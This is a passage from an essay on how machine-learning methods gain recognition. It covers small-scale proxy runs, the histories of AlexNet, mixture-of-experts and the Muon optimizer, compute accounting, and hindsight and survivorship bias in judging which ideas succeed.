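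Koh and colleagues used their measure on models with fewer than 100 million parameters to rank the 25 corpora from *DataDecide*, with a decision accuracy of 80.8%. The best existing measure needed at least 100 times as much compute to do equally well. But this test used science and common-sense questions, because MATH500 was too noisy even at the target size of 1.2 billion parameters. For mathematics, they mainly showed that their measure on a billion-parameter model tracked the progress of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters as all three sizes trained on more of the same corpus. This could help a developer decide whether to continue training, but it doesn't test the choice between many corpora. Their comparison across corpora at 7 billion parameters added only one new corpus.

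### What small runs cannot establish alone

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that small runs alone can never show that their results will carry over to large models. They treat a change in training like a treatment in a medical trial. Its effect is the expected result with the change minus the expected result without it, for a particular training recipe. Repeating the small runs makes the estimate of this effect more precise, and changing only one thing at a time shows that the change caused the difference. But the estimate is still for a small model, and researchers need a larger run to check whether a large model responds in the same way. They can't study a skill at all in models below the size at which it appears.

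Picking the best method is hardest for models so large that a developer can afford to train them only once. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) treats comparing methods at that scale as an open problem, because a method that does better in small runs can do worse in large ones, and nobody can train the alternatives at full scale to check.

König and colleagues also cite successful predictions. Developers at DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used 1,000 times less compute, and researchers have often predicted pre-training loss well. This is good evidence that loss can be predictable over a wide range. But DeepSeek predicted the result of only one recipe, and without a second model of the same size to compare, nobody can tell whether another recipe would have done better. Even an accurate forecast may not be precise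 enough to rank two recipes that perform similarly. König and colleagues add that, according to several reports, scaling laws for model and dataset size hold only while the mix of training data stays the same.

Their argument is logically sound, but it doesn't mean every new idea needs its own large run. König and colleagues accept that researchers can learn over time which kinds of result usually carry over to larger scales. Once several teams have checked small-run rankings of corpora against larger models, the next team can rely on their experience for similar corpora.

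Gaining that experience takes a lot of compute. Magnusson and colleagues used about 820,000 H100 hours, roughly 30% as many GPU hours as DeepSeek-V3's final training run. Their largest models were each trained with thousands of times less compute than DeepSeek-V3, so the results are weak evidence about rankings at the frontier. Frontier labs presumably have better records from their own large runs, but outsiders can't check them.

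### How much of the checking can be cheap

Suppose a team ranks 25 corpora at 150 million parameters and then trains only the best three at a billion. By a rough calculation from Magnusson and colleagues' numbers, the 25 small runs together take about half as much compute as one large run. The total is therefore about 3.5 large runs instead of 25, a saving of 86%. About six sevenths of the compute used still goes to the three large runs. Wang and Kanamori's estimated saving of 65.6% is smaller partly because they started with only seven options.

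Using small runs to pick a shortlist saves compute, but the shortlist may leave out the best option. A longer shortlist reduces this risk but takes more compute. If a team does too little tuning in the small runs, an unsuitable learning rate could also make the whole shortlist unreliable.

Small runs are usually enough to reject clearly inferior options, narrow the range of settings, and rank changes by loss when similar changes have held up at scale. Larger runs are necessary when small models lack the skill being measured, when the best setting changes with model size, or when a new kind of architecture has not been tested at scale. They can also reveal instability, as happened with HybridNorm.

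A lab can combine several changes that passed smaller tests in one large run, instead of doing a separate large run for each, and compare the result with the lab's forecast. If the model does as well as expected, the lab has good reason to keep the whole set, though it won't know how much each change contributed.

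## What did it take to convince the field?

If a lab combines several new methods in one large model and the model matches its forecast, the lab has convinced itself, but other developers may go on building as before. An idea gains recognition only when those developers change what they build, which can happen long after they have read, praised and cited it.

### How to date recognition

The earliest sign that the field is accepting an idea is that people other than its inventors get it to work. Later, its first use in a leading model shows that someone was willing to risk a large budget on it. The idea has become the default once developers who leave it out feel obliged to explain why.

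The gaps between these dates vary widely. SwiGLU, a small change to the calculation inside each layer of a transformer, appeared in February 2020, and Google used it a little over two years later in PaLM, its largest dense language model at the time. Grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory needed to serve a model, appeared in May 2023, and Meta used it in Llama 2 that July. Compute doesn't explain the difference, since Barnett puts both papers at around 10²¹ FLOP or less. By 2023, companies were serving language models to millions of people and wanted the memory savings immediately.

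Citations are easier to count than uses but don't measure the same thing, because researchers cite ideas they reject and stop citing ideas that everyone uses. Barnett's catalogue counts uses instead, so it is a list of recognised ideas, but it doesn't record who used each one first.

Colleagues in the same laboratory have more evidence for judging an idea than outsiders do. They can look at unpublished runs, ask what failed and repeat a test in the same code, while outsiders have a paper and perhaps a released model. A company may therefore adopt an idea years before its competitors do, and if it keeps its methods secret, outsiders cannot tell when it did so.

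The three histories below give the date, model size and training compute at each step. In each one, the large run may have supplied missing evidence, drawn attention to existing evidence, or made the idea useful for the first time.

### Convolutional networks

A *convolutional network* recognises images by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across them, so it can respond to the same pattern anywhere in an image. The design was decades old by 2011, but large versions took too long to train on ordinary processors. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described a program that trained these networks 10 to 60 times faster on graphics chips (GPUs).

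They gave no FLOP figures, but the layer sizes are enough for an estimate. Their best network for CIFAR-10, the set of small images in ten classes, did most of its work in one layer. That layer had 300 filters, each applied at 64 positions and reading nine values from each of 300 earlier maps:

64 × 300 × 300 × 9 ≈ 5.2 × 10⁷ multiplications per image

The other layers bring this to about 6.2 × 10⁷. Every multiplication comes with an addition, and training takes about three times as much work as simply running the network, which gives a factor of six:

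6 × 6.2 × 10⁷ × 50,000 images × 500 passes ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

The 500 passes are inferred from how quickly the team lowered the learning rate. An H100 running at full speed would need about nine seconds. The same calculation gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for all 61 CIFAR-10 runs in the paper.

| Step | Date | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 network of Cireşan and colleagues | January 2011 | 1.7 million | 9 × 10¹⁵ (arithmetic) |
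| Their committee of eight CIFAR-10 networks | February 2012 | 8 × 1.7 million | up to 1.2 × 10¹⁷ (arithmetic) |
| AlexNet, winner of the ImageNet contest | Autumn 2012 | 60 million | about 5 × 10¹⁷ (OpenAI's estimate) |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a survey of the compute behind well-known results. Where possible, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* counts operations as above. Otherwise it multiplies the training time by a third of the chips' rated speed, which is the speed it assumes the program achieved. The two methods agree closely for AlexNet, which trained for five to six days on two gaming cards. But for the 2011 network, the second method would give about fifteen times the count above, because the program seems to have achieved only a few per cent of the rated speed. Estimates based on training time can therefore badly overstate the operations in early GPU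 papers.

The results of January 2011 were encouraging but not decisive, so sceptics who worked on other methods had some reason to wait. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 19.51%, against a previous best of 20.40%. On NORB, a set of pictures of toys, it was 2.53% against 2.87%, but identical networks with different random starting weights varied by about 0.4 points. On handwritten digits, the new network only matched an earlier one without convolutions. Shifting the training images slightly at random had cut the CIFAR-10 error from about 29% to 20%, while tripling the number of filters cut it by less than one more point.

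The evidence was much stronger a year later. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) averaged the predictions of several networks and reached an error rate of 11.21% on CIFAR-10, down from the previous best of 18.50%. Even single networks trained on the unprocessed images averaged 15.91%. A committee of 25 networks, which took 37 hours to train on four GPUs, made half as many errors as people did in recognising German traffic signs. *Multi-column deep neural network for traffic sign classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2012) describes how the team had won the final of a public benchmark with this approach.

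The ImageNet contest in autumn 2012 was the event that changed other people's work. Teams had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and an answer counted as correct if the right class was among a program's five guesses. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody had entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and the best error rate in 2011 was 25.8%. In 2012, AlexNet, the only deep network entered, had an error rate of 16.4%. The next-best entry had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's.

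A contest like this partly solves the problem of poorly tuned baselines, because each group has an incentive to tune its own method well. Groups from Oxford, Amsterdam, Tokyo and Xerox all finished about ten points behind AlexNet. AlexNet combined convolutions with dropout, a large network and a fast GPU program, so its score doesn't show how much each contributed, but a competitor deciding what to build next could copy the whole combination.

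*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, records 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined. The vast majority of entries that year used deep convolutional networks, as did almost all of the 36 teams in 2014. The method had gone from a single entry to the contest's default in about a year. The 2013 winner chose its network designs with a technique from Zeiler and Fergus, whose network took twelve days to train on one GPU. OpenAI's estimate for that training is again about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so replicating the breakthrough took roughly as much compute as the original work.

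*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* quotes a later statement by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until that competition. They were not neutral observers, since all three had championed neural networks for years and Hinton was on the winning team, but their account fits the entry lists.

AlexNet's ImageNet result supplied some missing evidence, since success on traffic signs and tiny pictures didn't guarantee that the method would work on full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes. The attention it drew probably mattered more, because the people who needed convincing were already competing on this dataset and the margin was too large to overlook. Compute alone explains little. AlexNet used about four times as many operations as the CIFAR-10 committee had eight months earlier, and an H100 could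 repeat the whole run in about eight minutes.

### Mixture-of-experts

Mixture-of-experts has a longer history, and compute played a much larger part in it. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) presented language models with a layer of expert networks between LSTM layers and up to 137 billion parameters, when a billion was a lot. The LessWrong commenter from the first section estimated that the final runs used around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

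Four years later, in *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) applied the idea to the transformer and simplified it by sending each token to a single expert. They thought others had not taken it up because of its complexity, the overhead of communication between chips and unstable training. Their largest model had 1.6 trillion parameters.

| Step | Date | Parameters (used per token) | Training FLOP |
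|---|---|---|---|
| Expert layers between LSTM layers | 2017 | up to 137 billion (a small fraction) | about 10¹⁹ (commenter's estimate) |
| Switch Transformer | 2021 | 1.6 trillion (a small fraction) | about 8 × 10²² (Google's estimate) |
| Llama 3, a dense model | 2024 | 405 billion (all) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (arithmetic) |

Patterson and colleagues (2021) at Google calculated the Switch Transformer figure for a study of the energy used in training. The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from the usual approximation, with 14.8 trillion tokens.

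By early 2024, the leading companies had reached different conclusions about mixture-of-experts. In February, Google announced that Gemini 1.5 Pro used the design. Two months later, Meta released the first Llama 3 models, all of them dense. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, explains that the company chose a standard dense transformer over mixture-of-experts to keep training as stable as possible. Google had invented both the 2017 and 2021 versions and had seven years of experience with them, but Meta could see little of that experience beyond the published papers.

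Meta's choice of a dense model was reasonable. The published evidence conflicted, and Krajewski and colleagues did not explain Clark and colleagues' prediction in favour of dense models until 2024. A failure partway through a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would also have been extremely expensive, and the promised gain was uncertain.

DeepSeek-V3 reduced that uncertainty. DeepSeek published its methods and released a model that performed about as well as the best open dense models, and in January 2025 the model's low training cost became front-page news. Meta's next models, the Llama 4 family of April 2025, used mixture-of-experts, as did many of that year's other prominent open models, including Qwen3's largest version and OpenAI's gpt-oss. However, Meta may well have chosen mixture-of-experts before DeepSeek-V3 came out, since models are usually in preparation for many months before release.

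In this case, large runs did supply evidence that small ones could not. An eight-chip run could not settle the open questions, which were whether a cluster could keep thousands of chips busy while tokens moved between experts, and whether the work would stay evenly divided among the experts over trillions of tokens. Much of the compute also went into engineering a working version of a known idea, which is closer to validation than to recognition.

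Mixture-of-experts also became more useful as companies grew. All the parameters have to be in memory, even though each token uses few of them. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 gigabytes, slightly more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s can hold, while a dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on one H100. A company with enough customers to keep many servers busy can share that memory across many requests. A university group with one machine would often do better with the dense model, so some of the people who ignored mixture-of-experts in 2017 were right to ignore it for their own purposes.

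### Muon

In nine months, the Muon optimizer went from a hobbyist contest to training one of the largest open models. Most optimizers adjust each parameter separately, but Muon updates a whole matrix of parameters together. It reshapes each update to have about equal strength in every direction, so that a few directions don't account for most of the change.

Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, introduced the Muon optimizer in October 2024 in a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. The record fell from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The Muon run used less compute than the contest's original run, which trained a 124-million-parameter model on ten billion tokens, or 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual approximation.

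| Step | Date | Parameters (used per token) | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed record | October 2024 | 124 million (all) | under 7.4 × 10¹⁸ (arithmetic) |
| Moonlight | February 2025 | 16 billion (3 billion) | 1.0 × 10²³ (arithmetic) |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ (arithmetic) |

Jordan argued that a contest is better evidence than an ordinary paper, because anyone who thinks the old optimizer was badly tuned can tune it and retake the record. The same argument applies to ImageNet at a larger scale. Checking a claim in Jordan's contest took about three and a half H100 hours. But a contest tests only its own conditions, so a method could win at 124 million parameters and a few billion tokens and still fail in a long training run.

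Researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI found two such problems, described in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025). The parameters kept growing in longer training, so they added weight decay. Muon also made larger changes to matrices of some shapes than of others, so they rescaled the updates. They estimated that, with both corrections, Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, and they trained the Moonlight model to demonstrate it.

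A third problem appeared only at a larger size. A transformer scores how much one token should draw on another by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key. When Moonshot trained a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them in use for each token, the largest scores rose past 1,000. Scores that high make the model attend almost entirely to one token, and training can collapse. The *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes the fix. After every update, Moonshot checked the largest score in each attention head and, if it exceeded 100, shrank that head's query and key weights to bring it back to 100. For a score of 1,000, both sets of weights would be multiplied by √0.1, or about 0.32, which cuts their product to a tenth. With this fix, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss.

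Another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, used Muon for GLM-4.5, released the same month as Kimi K2. Moonshot and Zhipu had both used the optimizer for leading models before anyone independent had measured its benefit against comparably tuned optimizers. When Wen and colleagues later did so, they found a much smaller advantage than Moonshot had found.

The large runs supplied missing evidence, because no speed record could have exposed the runaway scores. But the problem appeared in a medium-sized run, and the team fixed it before starting the flagship, Kimi K2. That very long run confirmed that the fix worked and made Muon famous. It provided less evidence that Muon is *efficient*, because Moonshot didn't train a second trillion-parameter model with AdamW for comparison.

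### Charging a flagship run to an idea

Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 400,000 times as much compute as the speed-record run. Moonshot wanted the model anyway, as DeepSeek did with V3, so counting the whole run toward Muon's recognition would overstate the compute that recognition took, even if it dates from Kimi K2.

A better measure is the compute that the new method *added*. Suppose the run with the new method takes C operations, and the old method would need G times as many to produce an equally good model, where G is the compute-equivalent gain. Then

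added compute = C − G × C = −(G − 1) × C

If Muon works at all, the run that won it recognition, Moonshot's training of Kimi K2, saved compute. Wen and colleagues found Muon about 1.1 times as compute-efficient as AdamW on their largest models. If that held for Kimi K2, Moonshot would have needed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with AdamW, so Muon saved 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If Muon was twice as efficient, as Moonshot claimed, it saved 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

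Leaving the run out entirely would be wrong too, because it might have failed. Let p be the chance of failure and f the fraction of the run that the developer loses before going back to the old method. The gamble breaks even when the expected loss equals the expected saving:

p × f = (1 − p) × (G − 1)

If a failure wastes the whole run, a method with a gain of 1.1 is worth trying only when the chance of failure is below 9%. The limit is 50% for a gain of 2 and 86% for a gain of 7. If the developer notices the failure a tenth of the way through the run, the limit for a gain of 1.1 rises from 9% to 50%. These limits are based only on compute. A company that could also lose three months to a competitor has more reason to be cautious, which may be why Meta preferred a dense design even though plausible gains from mixture-of-experts would have justified considerable risk.

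The same calculation suggests that developers should count the compute for runs whose models nobody wanted as the compute used to convince people. Moonshot trained a twin of Moonlight with AdamW on 1.2 trillion tokens to compare the two. By the usual approximation, that run took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute for Kimi K2. Other such runs, including the medium-sized one with the runaway scores, would add to this figure, but Moonshot hasn't published enough to calculate the total.

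The distinction hardly matters for AlexNet. It was not meant to be a product, so its whole training run can fairly be counted as validation and recognition, and that run was tiny. Accounts that treat AlexNet, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as the moments when their ideas gained recognition are comparing a run done purely for research with two done to build products. Part of the apparent rise in the compute needed for recognition comes from products getting larger.

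Someone could extend Barnett's catalogue by adding the later papers that tested each idea at larger scale. They would have to separate comparison runs from the runs that trained products, because otherwise the totals would mostly measure how large a model each company wanted.

### Delays that more demonstrations would not have cured

Some ideas are adopted late because the available machines don't suit them. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can succeed because it fits the hardware and software of its time, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example of an idea that failed at first and succeeded later is deep neural networks. Their main ingredients, including convolutional designs and the standard training method, existed by the end of the 1980s. But neural networks need vast numbers of simple calculations at once, and the processors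 of the time did one calculation after another. Chips that could do many at once became common because of demand for video games.

The figures from Cireşan and colleagues support her point. In 2012, they estimated that an ordinary computer was more than 60,000 times as fast as one from the early 1990s, and that a carefully programmed graphics chip (GPU) was another 50 to 100 times faster. For the largest networks in their January 2011 paper, one pass through the data took 35 minutes on a GPU but more than 35 hours on an ordinary processor. They repeated the best NORB experiment 100 times with different starting weights. At five passes each, the 100 runs would have taken about 12 days on one GPU, compared with two years on one ordinary processor.

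Hardware held these ideas back because researchers couldn't easily run the experiments that would have persuaded anyone. FLOP counts don't show this effect. Two ideas may need the same number of operations, but if one runs at 3% of a chip's rated speed and the other at 50%, the first takes almost seventeen times as long. To show that an idea works well when it is badly suited to the hardware, a team therefore has to write faster software first, as Cireşan and colleagues did for convolutions.

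Hooker's argument is hard to test because we can name the ideas that eventually got suitable chips, but not the good ideas that never did. It also accounts for AlexNet's success better than for its timing. By 2011 anyone could buy the cards, and one of that year's ImageNet entrants had used a GPU to train a conventional classifier. Although the hardware obstacle was mostly gone, researchers took another year or two to change their minds.

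Late recognition is common in sciences that use little compute. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied the citations of 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the real curve stayed below the line in between. For each year t up to the peak:

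contribution to the score = (citations on the line − actual citations) ÷ max(1, actual citations)

The score is the sum over the years. A paper with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 citations in successive years follows the line and scores zero. One with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 scores 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. A paper that gets few citations for many years and then suddenly gets many has a very high score.

Ke and colleagues studied "sleeping beauties", papers that attract few citations for years and then many. They found no clear boundary between these and ordinary papers. Scores for delayed recognition ranged continuously from low to very high, so the longest delays are extreme cases of a common pattern. Some papers went largely unnoticed for most of a century, and many of the highest scorers became widely cited when researchers in another field found a use for them. One of these, Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines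 and planes to data, describes principal component analysis, a method that now appears in almost every introduction to machine learning.

Citation curves don't show why a paper was overlooked, and they track attention rather than use. The study also provides little evidence about machine learning, where most papers are too recent to have been overlooked for long. Even so, it undermines the common inference that a large run was necessary if an idea became popular only after it. The delay alone is no evidence of that, because scientists often overlook good ideas for years even when they have enough computing power.

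### Filter or convention

Engineers who insist on large demonstrations have a good case. Most of the transformer modifications that Narang and colleagues tested in a shared codebase brought no benefit, although their inventors had reported improvements. Small tests had not revealed Muon's runaway attention scores or HybridNorm's collapse at 3 billion parameters. A developer who believed every promising paper would waste far more compute on failures than it could gain from a few early successes. On this view, an idea remains unproven until it has worked in a large run.

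Several of the field's most widely used ideas spread after only small experiments. OpenAI's survey lists influential results that needed little compute. It puts the compute for the paper that introduced Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, below 0.0007 petaflop/s-days, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Word2Vec, a way of representing words as lists of numbers, took under 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the variational autoencoder, a method of generating images and other data, took under 5 × 10¹⁴, which an H100 could do in half a second. These figures are rough upper bounds, and OpenAI chose famous successes, but they show that researchers will adopt an idea based on small experiments when it is easy to try.

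Adam was easier to try than mixture-of-experts, which probably explains much of the difference. Someone could replace an older optimizer with Adam by changing a line or two of code, run it overnight and judge the result for themselves. Each adopter therefore supplied a little of the compute behind the evidence, usually in a run they were going to do anyway. Trying mixture-of-experts at a useful size required new software and a cluster, so those who couldn't afford a trial had to rely on somebody else's.

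A flagship run gives competitors evidence that a paper doesn't. A company that commits 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to an optimizer has presumably seen internal tests that satisfied it, and competitors can reasonably infer this without seeing the results. But the inference can mislead if the company's judgement is wrong. Meta made a comparable commitment when it built its largest model as a dense transformer, and anyone who followed it in 2024 had to switch designs the next year.

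A filter is most justified when an idea might become unstable or strain a large cluster, and a medium-sized run can catch much of that trouble, as it did for Muon. The need for a filter is a weak reason to demand a record-breaking model before taking a method seriously. Such models rarely have a baseline of the same size, so they are poor evidence of how much a method helps. Contests provided better evidence with far less compute. ImageNet changed computer vision with a run of 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Muon's speed record interested Moonshot within months. Both contests gave rival teams a common target and a reason to make the old method as good as they could.

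## How does hindsight make winners look easy to spot?

AlexNet, mixture-of-experts and Muon all had encouraging small results before they became famous. Three errors can lead people who know this outcome to conclude that a careful observer could have picked out the winners early.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how likely something was beforehand, once you know it happened. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), it arises because people don't realise how much learning the outcome has changed their view.

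*Survivorship bias* comes from the choice of what to study. A historian who studies only successful ideas can't tell how many failed ideas looked just as good at the same stage.

When researchers pick the best of many noisy results, it probably owes part of its lead to luck and so overstates the true effect. This is called the *winner's curse*. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes to the transformer, and their three baseline runs had a standard deviation of about 0.2 benchmark points. If all 19 changes had been useless and each had been run once with that much noise, the best would have seemed to add about 0.4 points on average.

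If true gains and noise both follow bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, researchers can correct for this:

expected true gain = measured gain × V ÷ (V + N)

V is the variance of the true gains among the candidates, and N is the variance of the noise. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 0.1 points and the noise has one of 0.2, V is 0.01 and N is 0.04, so a measured gain of 0.5 points corresponds to an expected true gain of only 0.1. V is hard to know in practice, so it is simpler to repeat the winning run with new seeds and ignore the original score.

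### Judging an outcome you already know

*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper by the psychologist Fischhoff (reprinted 2003), reported the classic experiments on hindsight bias. He gave students a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. The other four groups read the same text plus a sentence reporting one of the outcomes as true, so three of these groups got a false report.

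Fischhoff made 24 comparisons across six versions of the experiment. In every one, students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who didn't know the result, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one version, students who didn't know the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The effect tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, as most breakthroughs do in advance.

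The reported outcome also changed which facts students considered important. One fact in the text was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students rated its relevance 4.28 when given no result, 5.78 when told the British had won and 4.11 when told the Gurkhas had won. Someone who rereads an early machine-learning paper and finds the one table that pointed to its later success may likewise be giving that table more weight because they know the outcome.

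Learning an outcome can be a good reason to change one's mind, as Fischhoff acknowledges. The transformer's success is real evidence that its first results meant something, but it is a mistake to assume that people had this evidence in 2017. In Fischhoff's second experiment, students were told to answer as if they didn't know the result, yet knowing it still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In the third, students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the result, and the rise was 8.7 points.

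Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. An inventor's memory of when an idea began to look promising is therefore weak evidence without a dated note.

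Later studies mostly find a modest effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. The meta-analysis also found that the effect was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called the overall effect small in *The hindsight bias* (1991), an earlier review of 122 studies. They found a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations for groups of equal size.

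Direct replications of the 1975 work conflict. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. The failures may be a single experiment recorded twice, since their titles are similar and their results almost identical. One of them, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no significant difference in 431 people in Brazil, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size depends on the task, and judging battles and therapy cases is very different from judging training curves. Even a shift of ten points would be small compared with the distortion that survivorship can produce.

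### A thousand ideas

Suppose researchers propose 1,000 ideas, and 10 of them would matter at scale. A small test passes 90% of those 10 and 10% of the other 990.

| | Passes the small test | Fails the small test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters at scale | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Doesn't matter at scale | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Looking back, a historian finds that 9 of the 10 winners "worked at small scale". Looking forward, a researcher whose idea has just passed has a 9 in 108 chance of holding a winner, or 8.3%. Both figures describe the same test. They differ because winners are rare, as the calculation in odds shows:

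odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of winners ÷ pass rate of the rest)

= (1 ÷ 99) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 1 ÷ 11

The test is useful because it lets researchers drop 892 ideas while losing only one winner, and an idea that passes has an 8.3% chance of being a winner, up from 1%. A test that passed every winner would raise that chance only to 9.2%, while cutting the pass rate of the other ideas from 10% to 1% would raise it to 48%. A second test with the original pass rates would raise it to 45% if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two small runs against the same badly tuned baseline would tend to produce the same errors, so the second would add much less.

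The two sides of the dispute over Josephson's post rely on different probabilities. Whether researchers can *discover* important ideas with little compute depends on the chance that a winner passes a small test, which the 99 false alarms don't affect. The LessWrong commenter who disputed the post is right only if that chance is high, while anyone who thinks discovery itself requires large runs is right only if it is low.

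To judge whether researchers can validate ideas with little compute, we need to know the probability that an idea that passes small tests is a winner. People who expect rapid progress without large runs need this probability to become high after a series of such tests, while people who think large runs are indispensable need it to stay low. The fact that three famous ideas began in tiny experiments doesn't show that validation takes little compute. Another participant in the discussion asked whether false positives were also a problem. That doesn't rebut a claim about discovery alone, but it is the right objection to the stronger claim that small runs are enough for both discovery and validation.

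The historical record is usually worse evidence than the table, because developers seldom scale up an idea that has failed its small test. The tenth winner, which failed the test, then never becomes known, and the historian finds that nine out of nine winners worked at small scale. If the test had passed only half the winners, the historian would find five out of five. A good test and a poor one both have a perfect score in such a record, so the record can't be used to measure even the probability on which the discovery argument depends.

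### A record made of survivors

Barnett's catalogue contains only innovations that ended up in successful models. He finds that researchers could still have developed about half of them under a compute cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2. That share doesn't measure how many papers with equally small experiments led nowhere, or how many good ideas researchers missed because their experiments were too small. Adding the compute for failed runs, which Barnett's totals omit, would fix only part of the problem. To learn how well small experiments predict success, he would also need to know how promising the failed ideas looked early on.

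Josephson's team also worked from survivors, choosing algorithms that appeared repeatedly across families of models because these were more likely to be real improvements. That is a sensible way to choose what to test on a limited budget, but it excludes every idea that looked good in a small model and then disappeared. Those ideas would show how misleading small results can be.

The LessWrong commenter had warned that the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention were unrepresentative examples, and also expected large advances to help over a wide range of scales. If so, large advances would pass small-scale tests unusually often, and estimating a pass rate from them would overstate how often the modest refinements that make up much of Barnett's catalogue pass.

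The same thing happens with forecasts that people remember. One participant cited OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller as evidence that many advances can be extrapolated. Someone who regarded GPT-4.5 as a failure asked in reply whether OpenAI had known in advance how that model would turn out. Someone else had heard only rumours that its loss was good but its performance on tasks was poor. One celebrated success and one rumoured disappointment aren't enough to estimate a success rate.

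The transformer's history is easy to make neater than it was. In *You Could've Invented Transformers*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes a tutorial that would lead readers in logical steps from simple word-counting models to the transformer, until the design seems "obvious". He acknowledges that this history would be imaginary and that the real transformer came from "a huge amount of trial-and-error". His route includes MLP-Mixer, which appeared four years after the transformer, and he calls the step to attention the trickiest because it still isn't obvious.

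Gwern's remark is a useful warning, but he doesn't count how many designs were tried, and the final paper looks the same whether it was twenty or thousands. If the transformer's inventors tried twenty, their small experiments were a fairly good guide, but if they and others tried thousands, the published result shows only a small part of the search.

### Forecasts made before the result

A better test asks people to predict which ideas will work before they see the results. Wen, Si and colleagues (a different team from the one that compared optimizers) built one in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). Each question used two ideas from the same conference paper, which had been compared on at least three benchmarks. The forecaster read descriptions that left out the results and had to say which idea had won on more benchmarks.

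The team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs. Most had published on their assigned topic, and they spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote of the five was right for 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance. The five best experts, one per topic, had a combined accuracy of 60.0%.

The 60.0% illustrates the winner's curse, because Wen, Si and colleagues chose the best experts by their scores on the same questions. If five people guess independently on nine pairs each, the best of them will get about 69% right on average. Real experts share some opinions, which would lower this figure, but a best score of 60% is still no evidence that any of them had skill.

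The team then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it access to summaries of older papers. It was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without fine-tuning, it did no better than chance. With only 45 pairs, the 95% interval around 64.4% runs from about 50% to 77%, so the comparison with the experts is only suggestive. The full-set result is far more certain statistically, but it measures performance on published papers, whose authors chose what to include.

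The system might also have learned superficial clues, such as a tendency for the more elaborate method to win. Wen, Si and colleagues looked for such clues in 289 ways. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where a clue pointed to the right answer and 68.5% where it didn't, so the system evidently didn't rely on these clues alone. The team can't rule out that it partly relied on other clues.

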